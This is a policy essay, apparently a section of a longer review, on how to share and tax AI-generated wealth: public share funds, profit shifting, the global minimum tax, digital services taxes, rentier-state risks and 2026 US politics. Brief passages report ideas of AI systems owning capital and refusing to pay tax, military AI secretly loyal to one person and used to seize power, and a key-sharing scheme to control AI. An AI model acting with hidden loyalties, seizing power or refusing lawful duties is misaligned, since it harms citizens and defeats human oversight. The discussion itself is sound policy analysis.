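There is still a case for holding some AI shares. Korinek and Lockwood see broad ownership of AI companies as insurance against uncertainty about how AI will develop. The shares should be worth a lot if AI replaces many workers, and if it replaces few, the shares may disappoint but people will still have wages. But this insurance fails if competition pushes the price of AI down to little more than its cost, because workers could then lose their wages while AI companies made hardly any profit. And if the income goes to equipment, as Growiec and colleagues expect,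 a fund that owned only software companies would miss most of it. A broad fund like the one OpenAI suggests would be safer because nobody would have to guess which companies will profit.

### Governments as owners

The government also decides what AI companies may do. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that if the government owned 5 per cent of OpenAI, it would have a financial interest in its own decision about whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. If a delay cut the company's value by a tenth, the government would lose about $4 billion on paper. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit.

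However, the government already has such an interest through corporate tax, which at 21 per cent entitles it to more of a company's taxable profit than a 5 per cent shareholding would. The greater danger of a shareholding is favouritism. Corporate tax gives the government an interest in every profitable company, whereas a stake in OpenAI alone would give it a reason to favour OpenAI over its rivals. OpenAI wants other AI companies to contribute similar stakes, which would reduce this problem among the large companies but leave new competitors at a disadvantage.

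Sanders wants the public to have control as well as money. A seven-member commission would use the fund's votes to block decisions that hurt Americans. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The commission could stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, but a president with a friendly Congress could also fill it with people who used the votes to reward allies. David Sacks, who led AI policy in the Trump administration, warned against nationalisation, as Ma (2026) reported in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*.

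bturtel, in *AI Won't Create a Permanent Underclass. Socialism Will*, argues that governments can redistribute generously without directing production, as Denmark does. People could receive cash or shares, and companies would compete for their custom. Non-voting shares would fit this approach. They would give up the chance to stop a harmful decision from inside a company, but the government could still forbid the decision by law.

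### If people sell their stakes

Giving shares to individuals keeps politicians from controlling the shareholder votes, but people may sell their shares. In 1992 Russia began giving every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people needed money or doubted that the vouchers were worth much, and sold them cheaply. A small group of businessmen ended up with many of the most valuable companies, partly through rigged auctions later.

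People may have good reasons to sell even if they understand what they own. Suppose a stake pays $1,000 a year and its owner needs $5,000 for an urgent repair. If nobody will lend her the money, she may accept $5,000 for the stake, and the buyer will earn 20 per cent a year. If many people did this, ownership would become concentrated again.

Growiec and colleagues therefore say that people should not be able to transfer or accumulate these stakes. The economist John Roemer proposed something similar in 1994. Every adult would receive coupons to invest in companies through mutual funds. They couldn't exchange the coupons for cash, and the coupons would return to the state when they died. The government would also have to restrict borrowing against future dividends, or people could give up the income without selling the stake. Epoch AI mentions such a restriction for basic income and notes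 that Americans already can't borrow against their Social Security pensions.

A stake that nobody can sell or borrow against is much like a basic income that rises and falls with profits. The owner can't use it to start a business or pay for an emergency. But she has a legal claim to part of the profits, which a later government would find harder to reduce than a payment set in the yearly budget. She would also share in growth automatically, though in a bad year she would need other income or savings. A government could add a small fixed payment to the stake so that people could count on a minimum even when profits fell.

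## Can one country tax AI when companies and computing can move?

If a government taxes AI heavily, companies may report their profits in another country or build their next data centres there. Governments already compete for companies through lower taxes. The average corporate tax rate fell from about 28 per cent in 2000 to about 21 per cent in the early 2020s across the countries tracked by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that coordinates international tax rules.

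### How countries undercut each other

Suppose AI companies report $100 billion of profit in Eastland and the same in Westland, and both countries tax it at 40 per cent. Each collects $40 billion. Suppose also that for every percentage point of difference between their tax rates, $5 billion of profit moves to the country with the lower rate.

If Eastland cuts its rate to 30 per cent, it collects $45 billion and Westland only $20 billion. Westland does best by cutting to 25 per cent, which brings in $31 billion and leaves Eastland with $22.5 billion. They go on undercutting each other until both charge 20 per cent. Each then collects $20 billion, half as much as at the start, from the same profits.

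In general, the race stops at a rate of

*t = B/m*,

where *B* is the profit each country has when their rates are equal, and *m* is the profit that moves for each point of difference. If $10 billion moved per point, both countries would end up at 10 per cent.

Small countries gain most from undercutting other countries' tax rates because they have little revenue to lose. A country with $1 billion of AI profit collects $400 million at 40 per cent. If it cuts its rate to 10 per cent and attracts another $50 billion of profit, it collects $5.1 billion.

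### What can move and what can't

An AI company can move its profits abroad without moving its computers. Suppose British hospitals pay an AI company's British subsidiary £100 million, and the service costs £20 million to run. The subsidiary then pays a £75 million licence fee to a sister company in a tax haven, which owns the model. Only £5 million of profit remains in Britain, so corporation tax at 25 per cent raises £1.25 million instead of the £20 million it would have raised without the fee. Tax officials can challenge a fee that an independent company would not have agreed to pay. But few companies license anything like a leading AI model, so officials have little to compare the fee with.

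| Tax base | How easily it can leave | What a country can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reported profits | By changing the accounts | Limit deductions for fees paid to sister companies |
| Ownership of a model | By signing a contract | Tax licence fees as they leave the country |
| New data centres | Before construction starts | Keep taxes close to those elsewhere |
| Existing data centres | As equipment wears out | Tax them, at the risk of deterring new ones |
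| Land and grid connections | Not at all | Tax land and auction scarce connections |
| Customers | Rarely | Tax what they buy |

Even if a company can't escape a tax, it may pass it on to its customers. When Britain began taxing the local revenue of large technology companies at 2 per cent, Google added 2 per cent to the price of adverts shown in Britain, and Amazon raised its fees for British sellers.

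### How strongly do profits and wealth respond?

On average, companies move less profit than the race between Eastland and Westland might suggest. Wossnig relies on a 2017 review by Jost Heckemeyer and Michael Overesch, which found that a subsidiary reports about 0.8 per cent less profit for each percentage-point rise in its tax rate. A ten-point difference would therefore shift about 8 per cent of its profit. But some companies shift far more. Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated that 36 per cent of the profits multinationals made outside their home countries in 2015 ended up in tax havens. Companies that earn their money from patents and software, as AI companies do, can shift profits most easily.

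Real investment also responds to tax rates. In a 2003 survey of earlier studies, Ruud de Mooij and Sjef Ederveen found that foreign investment typically rises by about 3.3 per cent when a country cuts its tax rate by one percentage point. If investment responded that much, Eastland and Westland would stop cutting their tax rates at about 30 per cent.

Evidence on wealth taxes is mixed. Katrine Jakobsen and colleagues found that each percentage point of wealth tax reduces the number of very wealthy residents by about 2 per cent. Marius Brülhart and colleagues found that, across Swiss cantons, a one-percentage-point cut in the tax raised declared wealth by at least 43 per cent after six years. About a quarter of the increase came from people moving. This is a large response, but a one-point wealth tax takes a fifth of a 5 per cent return, moving between cantons is easy, and Swiss banks did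 not report customers' wealth to the tax authorities.

Wossnig cites the Swiss study but assumes that a 1 per cent wealth tax reduces declared wealth by less than 1 per cent. He is therefore probably much too optimistic in finding that a 2 per cent tax would cut the Gini coefficient for household wealth from 0.63 to 0.15.

### A country that imports its AI

Wossnig's simulation is more useful for comparing taxes on foreign AI companies. It models 2,000 people over 600 periods in a country resembling Britain. Robots gradually take over routine work and AI takes over office work. A foreign company owns the AI and charges a licence fee worth about 13 per cent of national output.

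Corporate tax raises almost nothing from this arrangement because the fee is deductible and competition eliminates most other profits. The table shows what other taxes achieve once automation is nearly complete.

| Policy | Revenue, share of output | Foreign share of the country's capital |
|---|---|---|
| No tax on AI or robots | 0.0% | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5% | 64% |
| 10% levy on the value AI produces locally | 3.7% | 51% |
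| Robot tax and AI levy together | 5.2% | 48% |
| 30% tax on licence fees, paid out to residents | 4.0% | 40% |

Foreign ownership grows because the AI company uses its fees to buy local businesses. The 69 per cent figure is an extreme case because Wossnig leaves out trade in goods, so the company has nothing else to buy. If it took all its fees home as goods, it would own none of the country's capital, but local investment would fall and output would be about a quarter lower.

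The AI levy applies to AI used in the country wherever the computers are, so moving data centres abroad does not reduce its revenue. But the government does lose revenue if the company can report its fees abroad. With a full set of taxes in place, revenue falls from 7.6 to 5.3 per cent of output. Foreign ownership rises from 34 to 48 per cent, because the company reinvests the tax it avoids. A levy therefore needs rules that stop companies from disguising local sales as something else.

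Taxing the company may also lead it to offer less capable AI in the country. In Wossnig's main test of this, output ends up about a fifth lower than without the tax. Revenue still rises with the tax rate, at least up to 40 per cent. But he limits how much damage the tax can do each period, so the model can't rule out that a high rate would reduce revenue.

If free models became as good as the foreign company's, the licence fee would disappear, and so would the foreign ownership it pays for. But there would be nothing left to tax, as with breaking up a monopoly.

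When a country owns the AI, as the United States does, the fees go to local owners and make them richer. Wealth inequality is then higher, with a Gini coefficient of 0.60 instead of 0.54, but the government can tax the owners directly because they live there.

The ranking of the taxes holds for larger and smaller licence fees. The amounts depend on a fee that Wossnig assumed rather than estimated, and he notes that leading AI companies were still losing money. He also assumes that the foreign company bears the tax. If the company raised its prices, as Google did, residents would pay much of the tax. The 30 per cent tax on licence fees also exceeds the limits in most tax treaties.

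### Why Trammell and Patel want a global capital tax

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a widely discussed essay from the end of 2025, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue for international action. They start with the French economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to become more concentrated unless wars or heavy taxes interrupt it. They think Piketty was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands gains little from a third hammer, so when rich people accumulate more hammers, each hammer earns less and wages rise. But once robots can use the hammers, they argue, owners can keep accumulating them without driving down their own returns.

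If everyone then saved the same fraction of income and earned the same return, income inequality would settle at a very high level. Trammell and Patel give a Gini coefficient of 0.95 as an illustration. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But rich people usually save more and earn more on what they save. If a billionaire's fortune grows by 22 per cent a year and a small saver's by 20 per cent, the ratio between them doubles every 42 years, with no limit.

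The difference in returns could persist because many fast-growing companies sell shares only to large investors. Private companies' share of US corporate capital rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent recently. Today some founders with good ideas become richer than people with long-held fortunes, but once AI systems do the work of entrepreneurs, the owners of those systems will keep the gains.

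Trammell and Patel would therefore tax capital heavily, at rates that rise with wealth. They accept that such taxes would slow growth more than they do now, because growth would come mainly from saving. Large inheritances would be a good place to start. About half of what people leave behind is money they expected to spend themselves, so taxing inheritances should reduce saving less than other taxes on capital would.

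They don't think taxes on land and other natural resources could replace a capital tax. Excluding urban land, these resources earn about 5 per cent of world income. Even a tax that took all of that income would raise less than half the gross cost of the $12,000 basic income.

### Would capital become more mobile?

Full automation would make it easier for capital to escape such a tax. Suppose an owner has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one raises its tax, so she reinvests all her returns in the other. She would have twice as much capital in the lower-tax country after about eight years at a 5 per cent return, but after only about seven months at a 100 per cent return. The capital she already has in the higher-tax country would also shrink quickly if it were AI chips, which lose about 30 per cent of their value each year. If she stopped replacing them, half their value would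 be gone in two years.

Companies today also need to be where there are skilled workers. A fully automated factory could operate in an uninhabited region, and perhaps eventually at sea or in space.

Low-tax countries could then become too powerful to pressure. In 2010 the United States passed a law threatening foreign banks with a 30 per cent tax on certain payments unless they reported their American customers, and Switzerland largely gave up its banking secrecy. The threat worked because Switzerland's economy was small. But suppose a low-tax country starts with 1 per cent of the world's capital and doubles it every year, while capital elsewhere grows by half each year. Within 16 years, that country would have more capital than the rest of the world combined. Christiano expected low-tax countries to gain ground only slowly, which would be right if taxes affected growth much less than in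 this example.

### What critics replied

Tom Holden objected that governments could tax consumption instead. Trammell and Patel accepted in a footnote that this would also reduce after-tax inequality. A consumption tax would need less international agreement because, as they say, people care much more about where they live than about where their capital is. They still object that rich people may postpone spending until a later government cuts the rate, and that owners would keep the economic power that comes with wealth.

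Governments can also tax residents on the wealth they hold anywhere in the world. The United States already taxes its citizens' income even if they live abroad. This gives owners no reason to move their data centres, though they may move themselves or hide their wealth. Countries would still have to share information, but they wouldn't all have to charge the same rate. Trammell and Patel are right that governments would need to cooperate, but they probably overstate how much agreement on tax rates that would take.

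*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) separates the claim that labour's share of income will fall to zero from the claim that a global capital tax is needed. The distinction matters because wages could become a negligible share of income without capital taxes being the only remedy. Albrecht found the essay he discusses hard to follow because it combines questions about how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax.

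Another critic, a co-author of the work on gradual disempowerment, commented under the essay that AI systems would probably end up owning the capital, as Millidge argues. The heirs of today's rich would then lose out too, and coordinating tax rates would not help if AI could refuse to pay.

### The global minimum tax

Pillar Two, a minimum tax on company profits, is the closest thing today to a coordinated capital tax. More than 135 countries backed it in 2021. Multinationals with revenue above €750 million are supposed to pay at least 15 per cent wherever they operate, as the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two* explains.

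Suppose a company with a German parent earns €1 billion in a country that taxes it at 5 per cent. That country can charge a further 10 per cent, or €100 million, through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, Germany can collect the money from the parent. If Germany doesn't either, other countries where the group operates can. The low-tax country can't attract the company by giving up the €100 million, so it may as well collect the money itself.

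Some low-tax countries have done well from this. Ireland expects €5 billion from its top-up tax next year and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost* (The Irish Times, 2026). Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda also expect large gains, according to the Financial Times, cited in *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026).

The United States withdrew its support in January 2025 and threatened to retaliate against countries that applied the rules to American companies. A year later, 147 countries and territories agreed on a compromise. American groups still owe any domestic top-up tax, but from 2026 neither the parent company's country nor third countries can charge them a top-up tax under the global rules, according to EY (2026). Grant Thornton reports that the United States is the only country listed as qualifying for this exemption.

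This matters for AI because many of the leading companies are American. If the company in the example had an American parent and the low-tax country charged no top-up, no other country could collect the €100 million under Pillar Two. US minimum taxes limit what the company could save, but countries can again gain by undercutting each other's tax rates. The agreement still treats domestic top-up taxes as "a primary mechanism", according to the OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package*.

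The minimum tax does less to stop countries competing for data centres than for profits recorded there only on paper. Each year, companies can exclude profits equal to a percentage of the value of their buildings and equipment, which will eventually be 5 per cent. At that rate, a data centre worth €10 billion could earn €500 million a year exempt from the minimum tax. The 2026 agreement also protects some tax incentives tied to real activity, and Speck asks whether countries will now compete through incentives instead.

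A 15 per cent minimum would not have helped Eastland and Westland in the original example, because they stopped cutting their rates at 20 per cent. If profits moved twice as easily, the minimum would stop them at 15 per cent instead of 10. It could therefore prevent the deepest tax cuts, but 15 per cent is far below the steep tax that Trammell and Patel want.

### Digital services taxes and American tariffs

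Countries that import AI can tax local revenue instead of profit. More than a dozen countries had digital services taxes by June 2026, according to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026). These taxes usually apply only to the largest technology companies, which are mostly American, and US governments have long treated them as discriminatory.

American pressure has often worked. Wossnig reports that Canada repealed its digital services tax, India dropped a similar one and Italy agreed to reform its own. On 26 June 2026, President Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on all goods from any country that imposed such a tax, even if it had a trade deal with the United States. The EU had ratified its trade deal with the United States the day before, and it refused to back down, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital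 services taxes*. It is unclear whether Trump could carry out the threat quickly, because the Supreme Court struck down his earlier country-by-country tariffs in February and the law he used to replace them allows tariffs for only 150 days.

Suppose a country with an output of $3 trillion raises $1 billion a year from its digital services tax and sells the United States $60 billion worth of goods a year. If the United States retaliated with a tariff that halved those sales, and each lost dollar of sales reduced the country's income by 20 cents, the country would lose $6 billion a year and would do better to drop the tax. But in Wossnig's automated economy, the AI levy would raise 3.7 per cent of output, or $111 billion a year. The country could lose much more in a trade dispute and still benefit from keeping the levy, though the United States would also have more reason to fight it.

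A general consumption tax is easier to defend because it treats domestic and foreign suppliers alike. But residents would pay most of it, so it would capture little of a foreign company's profits.

Countries still want an international solution. At the end of October 2026, members of the OECD's tax forum asked the OECD for a plan to continue work on taxing the digital economy, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*.

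### Countries without AI companies or data centres

A country can't redistribute income it never receives. Suppose a poor country has an average income of $2,000, and a quarter of it comes from call centres and clothing factories that serve foreign customers. A 30 per cent income tax can fund a payment of $600 a year to everyone. If the foreign customers switch to machines in other countries and the workers find no other work, the average income falls to $1,500 and the payment to $450.

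A levy on local AI sales would raise little. If people in this country spent 2 per cent of their income on foreign AI, a 10 per cent levy would bring in $3 a head. They could still gain a lot from AI, for example through cheap medical advice or teaching, but their government would have little new revenue to distribute.

For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Trammell and Patel attribute this to poor countries' plentiful labour, which became much more productive once these countries imported machines and methods. With full automation, extra labour would no longer attract capital, and each country's relative income would depend mainly on how much capital it started with. Countries with cheap energy might still attract data centres, as the Gulf states do now. But natural resources account for only a small share of world income, and foreigners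 own many of the resources in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* points out that inequality among a country's own people is the same whether the gains go to foreign owners or to autonomous AI, since neither's income reaches the local population. The difference still matters in practice, because foreign owners have governments that can tax them and share the proceeds.

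A poor country could also buy foreign shares while its people still earn wages. If it invested $100 per person and the investment grew by 20 per cent a year, each person's stake would be worth about $3,800 after 20 years. But in a country with an average income of $1,500, $100 is about 7 per cent of a person's yearly income.

Transfers between countries could do more. One per cent of world output, about $1.2 trillion, would be enough to give $400 a year to each of the poorest 3 billion people. Rich countries spent about a third of 1 per cent of their income on foreign aid in 2024 and have since cut it. Trammell and Patel consider redistribution on this scale even more "utopian" than a global capital tax.

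## Would governments go on redistributing once they no longer need workers?

Several writers worry that full automation would leave most of a rich country's citizens with almost as little power over its government as poor people abroad, who neither vote in its elections nor pay its taxes. Governments now have selfish reasons to keep their own people healthy, educated and reasonably content, because those people do the work, pay the taxes and serve in the army. If machines did the work and the fighting, and the machines' owners paid the taxes, a basic income would depend on existing laws and on the goodwill of whoever held power.

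### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect governments that rely on taxes from AI companies to neglect their people, as many that rely on oil revenue do. Suppose a year of schooling costs the state $15,000 and adds $100,000 to a pupil's lifetime earnings. At a 30 per cent tax rate, the state gets $30,000 back. If the pupil will never find work, the state gets nothing back, and a ruler who cared only about revenue would close the school. Parents might still prefer human teachers to machines, but Drago and Laine point out that this preference wouldn't help if nobody with money had a reason to fund schools.

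Laine had argued earlier that automation would also lock people into their current social positions. Today it is hard to buy talent with money alone. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before SpaceX began, and he had far more money, yet SpaceX overtook Blue Origin. If anyone who could afford the chips could copy the best AI engineer, talented people without money would lose their main way of overtaking the rich. A basic income might end poverty without changing this. Laine also cites the historian Walter Scheidel, who found that large falls in inequality have nearly always followed wars, revolutions, epidemics or the collapse of states.

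*The benevolence of the butcher*, an online essay, takes its title from Adam Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the butcher's self-interest. It imagines 10,000 people who own all the AI and robots and trade only with one another. A strike by everyone else would have no effect, because nobody would want their labour.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) applies the argument to soldiers, police and officials. Governments need the cooperation of these people, who sometimes refuse. In August 1991 a Soviet commando unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev soon collapsed. An automated force might obey whoever controlled it.

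The paper also warns that redistribution can make people more dependent on the state. Citizens have some power over a government that depends on their taxes, but the government gains power over them if they come to depend on its payments. Kuwait's government, which is funded mainly by oil, has stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship since 2024, putting their state jobs and benefits at risk. A basic income that officials could withdraw from individuals would give them the same power over everyone.

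### What happens in countries that live on oil?

Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government lives mainly on income from resources such as oil. Drago and Laine's first example of the resource curse is the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals while almost three-quarters of its people live on less than $2.15 a day. This is weak evidence, because untapped minerals don't fund a government, and decades of war could also explain the poverty.

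They also cite a better comparison, by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Each country earned slightly over $8,000 a person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under one autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share oil money when they fear being overthrown. Oman's sultan came to power during a communist-backed rebellion, and he built clinics and schools partly to win people over.

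Irwin and colleagues use the resource curse to argue for passing AI taxes early, but they exaggerate when they say that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both governments provide their citizens with extensive public services.

Research covering many countries only partly supports the idea of a resource curse. Tomas Havranek and colleagues reviewed 43 studies of natural resources and economic growth. About 40 per cent of the estimates showed harm, 40 per cent showed no clear effect and 20 per cent showed a benefit. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked countries as far back as 1800 and found no sign that resource wealth made them more autocratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied that foreign companies took most of the oil profits until the 1970s. They found that oil did help autocrats stay in power once governments took over the oil fields.

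The effect also depends on what a country was like before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway had been a stable democracy with honest officials for decades before it struck oil. Drago and Laine treat it as an exception that few countries could copy. But several of the countries with the most advanced AI companies are established democracies, so Norway may be a better guide to their future than Equatorial Guinea.

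Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes provided 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, whereas oil provides about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. A rising share from corporate taxes would show that a government depended less on its people's earnings, but not that it had begun to neglect them, since Norway's government has not neglected its people despite its oil revenue.

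No oil state fully tests the argument, because all of them still need human workers. But in Qatar most of those workers are foreigners, who make up about nine-tenths of the population. The economy could manage without most citizens' labour, yet citizens receive generous benefits. The migrants it depends on receive few and can't vote. So being useful to an economy is neither necessary nor sufficient for getting a share of its wealth. However, Qatar has few citizens, and its rulers rely on their loyalty.

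### Why did governments start to share?

History suggests that governments extended voting rights and welfare more because of war and fear of revolution than because they needed skilled workers. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that European elites extended the vote to prevent revolution. Promises of higher wages or poor relief could lapse once protests ended, but the vote let people keep demanding a share. Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen found supporting evidence in European data from 1820 to 1938, when governments were more likely to extend the vote after revolutions broke out in other countries. In the 1880s Otto von Bismarck introduced health insurance and pensions in Germany partly to draw workers away from the socialists.

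Mass armies mattered as well. Britain gave the vote to almost all men and many women in 1918, after a war fought partly by men who could not vote. The United States raised its top income tax rate from 15 per cent in 1916 to 77 per cent in 1918. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that countries with mass armies in the First World War raised taxes on the rich much more than countries that stayed out.

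Even public schooling had mixed motives. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites Agustina Paglayan's work as evidence that states educate their people because they depend on them. Her research does show this, but the states she studied often expanded primary schools after civil wars to teach children obedience.

Drago and Laine give a much older military example. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite with bronze weapons and chariots could dominate everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many ordinary men, and inequality fell as power spread. Armed robots could reverse that change if a few people controlled them.

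If this reading of history is right, automating the police and army would weaken citizens more than automating office work would. A government that no longer needed accountants would still have to worry about mass protests in the capital as long as its soldiers were human.

### Could voters protect themselves?

People who don't work can still vote for redistribution. Retired Americans receive Social Security pensions costing about 5 per cent of GDP, and politicians rarely dare to cut them, although the economy doesn't need pensioners' labour. The comparison is encouraging but incomplete, since pensioners can say that they paid for their pensions, and younger voters support the system because they expect to grow old. In a post-labour economy nearly every voter would depend on transfers, so transfers should easily win a majority, and the danger would be that the government ignored the vote.

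Supporting people would also become cheap. US output is now roughly $100,000 a person. If it grew tenfold, paying everyone $20,000 would take 2 per cent of it, so even rulers who were only slightly generous might pay. Drago and Laine answer that greed has no natural limit. The case of Equatorial Guinea supports their view, because its rulers could easily have afforded clinics but did not fund them.

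Suppose rulers are completely selfish and share income only to prevent a revolt. If a revolt would succeed with probability *q* and cost them everything, the most they would pay each person is

*qY*,

where *Y* is output per person. With output at $100,000 and a 20 per cent chance of a successful revolt, that is $20,000. If output grows tenfold and the chance falls to 2 per cent, it is still $20,000. If surveillance and armed drones cut the chance to 0.1 per cent, it is $1,000. Growth therefore protects people from selfish rulers only if their power to resist shrinks more slowly than the economy grows.

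Competition between countries is a weaker threat to redistribution than Drago and Laine suggest. Suppose one country spends 2 per cent of its income on its people and reinvests the rest, while a rival reinvests everything at the same rate of return. By Christiano's formula, when the rival has grown 1,000-fold, the first country will have grown 871-fold. Few governments would let their people starve to avoid losing about 13 per cent of their country's relative size. But if the first country spent 12.4 per cent, the present cost of a $12,000 basic income, it would have grown only 425-fold. A large payment could therefore put a country at a serious disadvantage in a long arms race.

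Others think that people would lose their economic leverage too slowly for this to be the main danger. A small group might use AI to seize power, or to persuade voters to hand it over, long before wages disappeared. Tom Davidson and colleagues warned in 2025 that military AI might be secretly loyal to one person, who could then take over without persuading any soldiers. Safeguards against this include independent checks on military AI and laws that forbid it to follow illegal orders. These safeguards would be urgent even if everyone still had a job. The two dangers also reinforce each other. A general strike helped to defeat a coup in Germany in 1920, but strikes would be useless against rulers who didn't need workers.

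### What could safeguards withstand?

A constitutional right can protect people from a government that needs to save money but still obeys its courts. In 2009, during a severe financial crisis, Latvia cut pensions by 10 per cent. The constitutional court struck down the cut within months, and the government paid the money back. US pensioners have weaker protection, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1960 that they have no contractual right to Social Security and that Congress can change it.

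Drago and Laine suggest that constitutions require governments to meet basic needs. Courts may find such a requirement hard to enforce. South Africa's constitution promises access to adequate housing, and in 2000 its Constitutional Court ruled that the government had failed Irene Grootboom and her neighbours, who were living in desperate conditions. But the judges did not order the government to give her a house, and she died in 2008 without one. A right to a stated share of national income would leave judges less to interpret.

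Constitutional rights protect people only when they are enforced. The US constitution has forbidden racial discrimination in voting since 1870. But Louisiana adopted rules that cut the number of registered black voters from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904, and effective federal protection came only in 1965. Louisiana's landowners depended heavily on black workers throughout this period, so being economically useful didn't protect their votes either.

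Assets in people's own names would protect them from a government that stopped paying, but less so from one that tried to take the assets. In 2008 Argentina took over private pension accounts worth almost $30 billion and promised their owners state pensions instead. Two years later Hungary's government threatened savers with the loss of future state pension rights if they kept their private accounts, and about 97 per cent gave them up. Both countries held competitive elections at the time. A government might find it harder to take shares in foreign companies held through foreign banks, but it could still order residents to move them into the country.

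*The benevolence of the butcher* argues that shares are "just pieces of paper" if a few people control the AI itself. It proposes giving everyone part of a secret digital key that the AI would require before accepting orders. The key should be divided so that thousands or millions of people acting together could refuse their consent, but one person couldn't paralyse the country. This could in principle work even against a government that ignored its courts. The essay doesn't explain how to build such a system, and whoever ran the data centres might build a second AI that needed no key.

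Drago and Laine would also forbid AI systems to own assets, hold shares or sit on company boards. *Gradual Disempowerment* includes similar limits among its proposals but expects them to be mostly stopgaps. A company might keep human managers if they reduced its profits by 1 per cent, but if they halved its profits, it would look for a loophole or a country without the rule.

All these measures would be easier to pass while strikes are still disruptive and governments still need income tax. Irwin and colleagues want AI taxes in place before governments lose their reasons to pass them. Drago and Laine would also use this period to strengthen democracy by speeding up courts and legislatures and limiting political donations. To extend it, they favour AI that makes workers more useful, though they accept that this can't keep people economically important forever.

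Passing a redistribution law early gives it supporters, but the payments can still fall behind earnings. In 1980 Britain began raising its basic state pension in line with prices instead of earnings. Pensioners could buy as much as before, but over about three decades the pension shrank from roughly a quarter of average earnings to a sixth. Linking payments to national income, as Korinek and Juelfs suggest, would prevent this, but it could not stop a government that no longer had to answer to voters from cutting them.

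### American politics in late 2026

For now, American voters have a lot of influence, and they are increasingly worried about AI. In September, 53 per cent of Democrats, 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans considered its risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

Support for sharing AI companies' wealth is broad. In a July survey, 69 per cent of respondents backed making the companies hand half their stock to a public wealth fund (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). *More and more US employees back forcing AI companies to transfer half* (Cawley, 2026) describes the supporters as employees, so the sample may have left out people without jobs. Americans were more evenly divided on basic income in 2020, when a Pew Research Center survey found 45 per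 cent in favour of giving every adult $1,000 a month and 54 per cent against. Opinion on basic income may have changed since then, because AI has changed a lot.

The policy group CSAIP surveyed 56,000 Americans on 79 economic policies, including AI taxes, a wealth fund and wage insurance. In *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026), it warns that some policies big enough for the problem will struggle to win public support. Voters may therefore prefer measures that punish AI companies to ones that would replace lost incomes.

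AI companies and their investors have tried to influence elections through super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. By April it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has support from Anthropic, which gave money to an associated non-profit on condition that the money not be spent on elections.

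According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats. More than a quarter of that went to one Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written a state AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

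As public anger about data centres and jobs grew, the super PACs mostly avoided close races. Just before the election, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million, in support of a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and she lost. On election day, voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, according to Stan.

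These results don't prove that money from AI companies has little influence. Republicans had a bad election nationally, so the ones the super PACs backed might have lost anyway. Donations to candidates in safe seats can still buy goodwill in Congress. The companies could also afford to spend far more. It would be worth spending over 100 times the $79 million to defeat a tax that would cost them $10 billion a year.

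Democrats won both houses of Congress in the 2026 midterms, taking at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, argues that voters backed rules for AI and that her party can't wait until 2028 to deliver them (2026, *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*). But President Trump can still veto federal bills (Revell, 2026, *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*).

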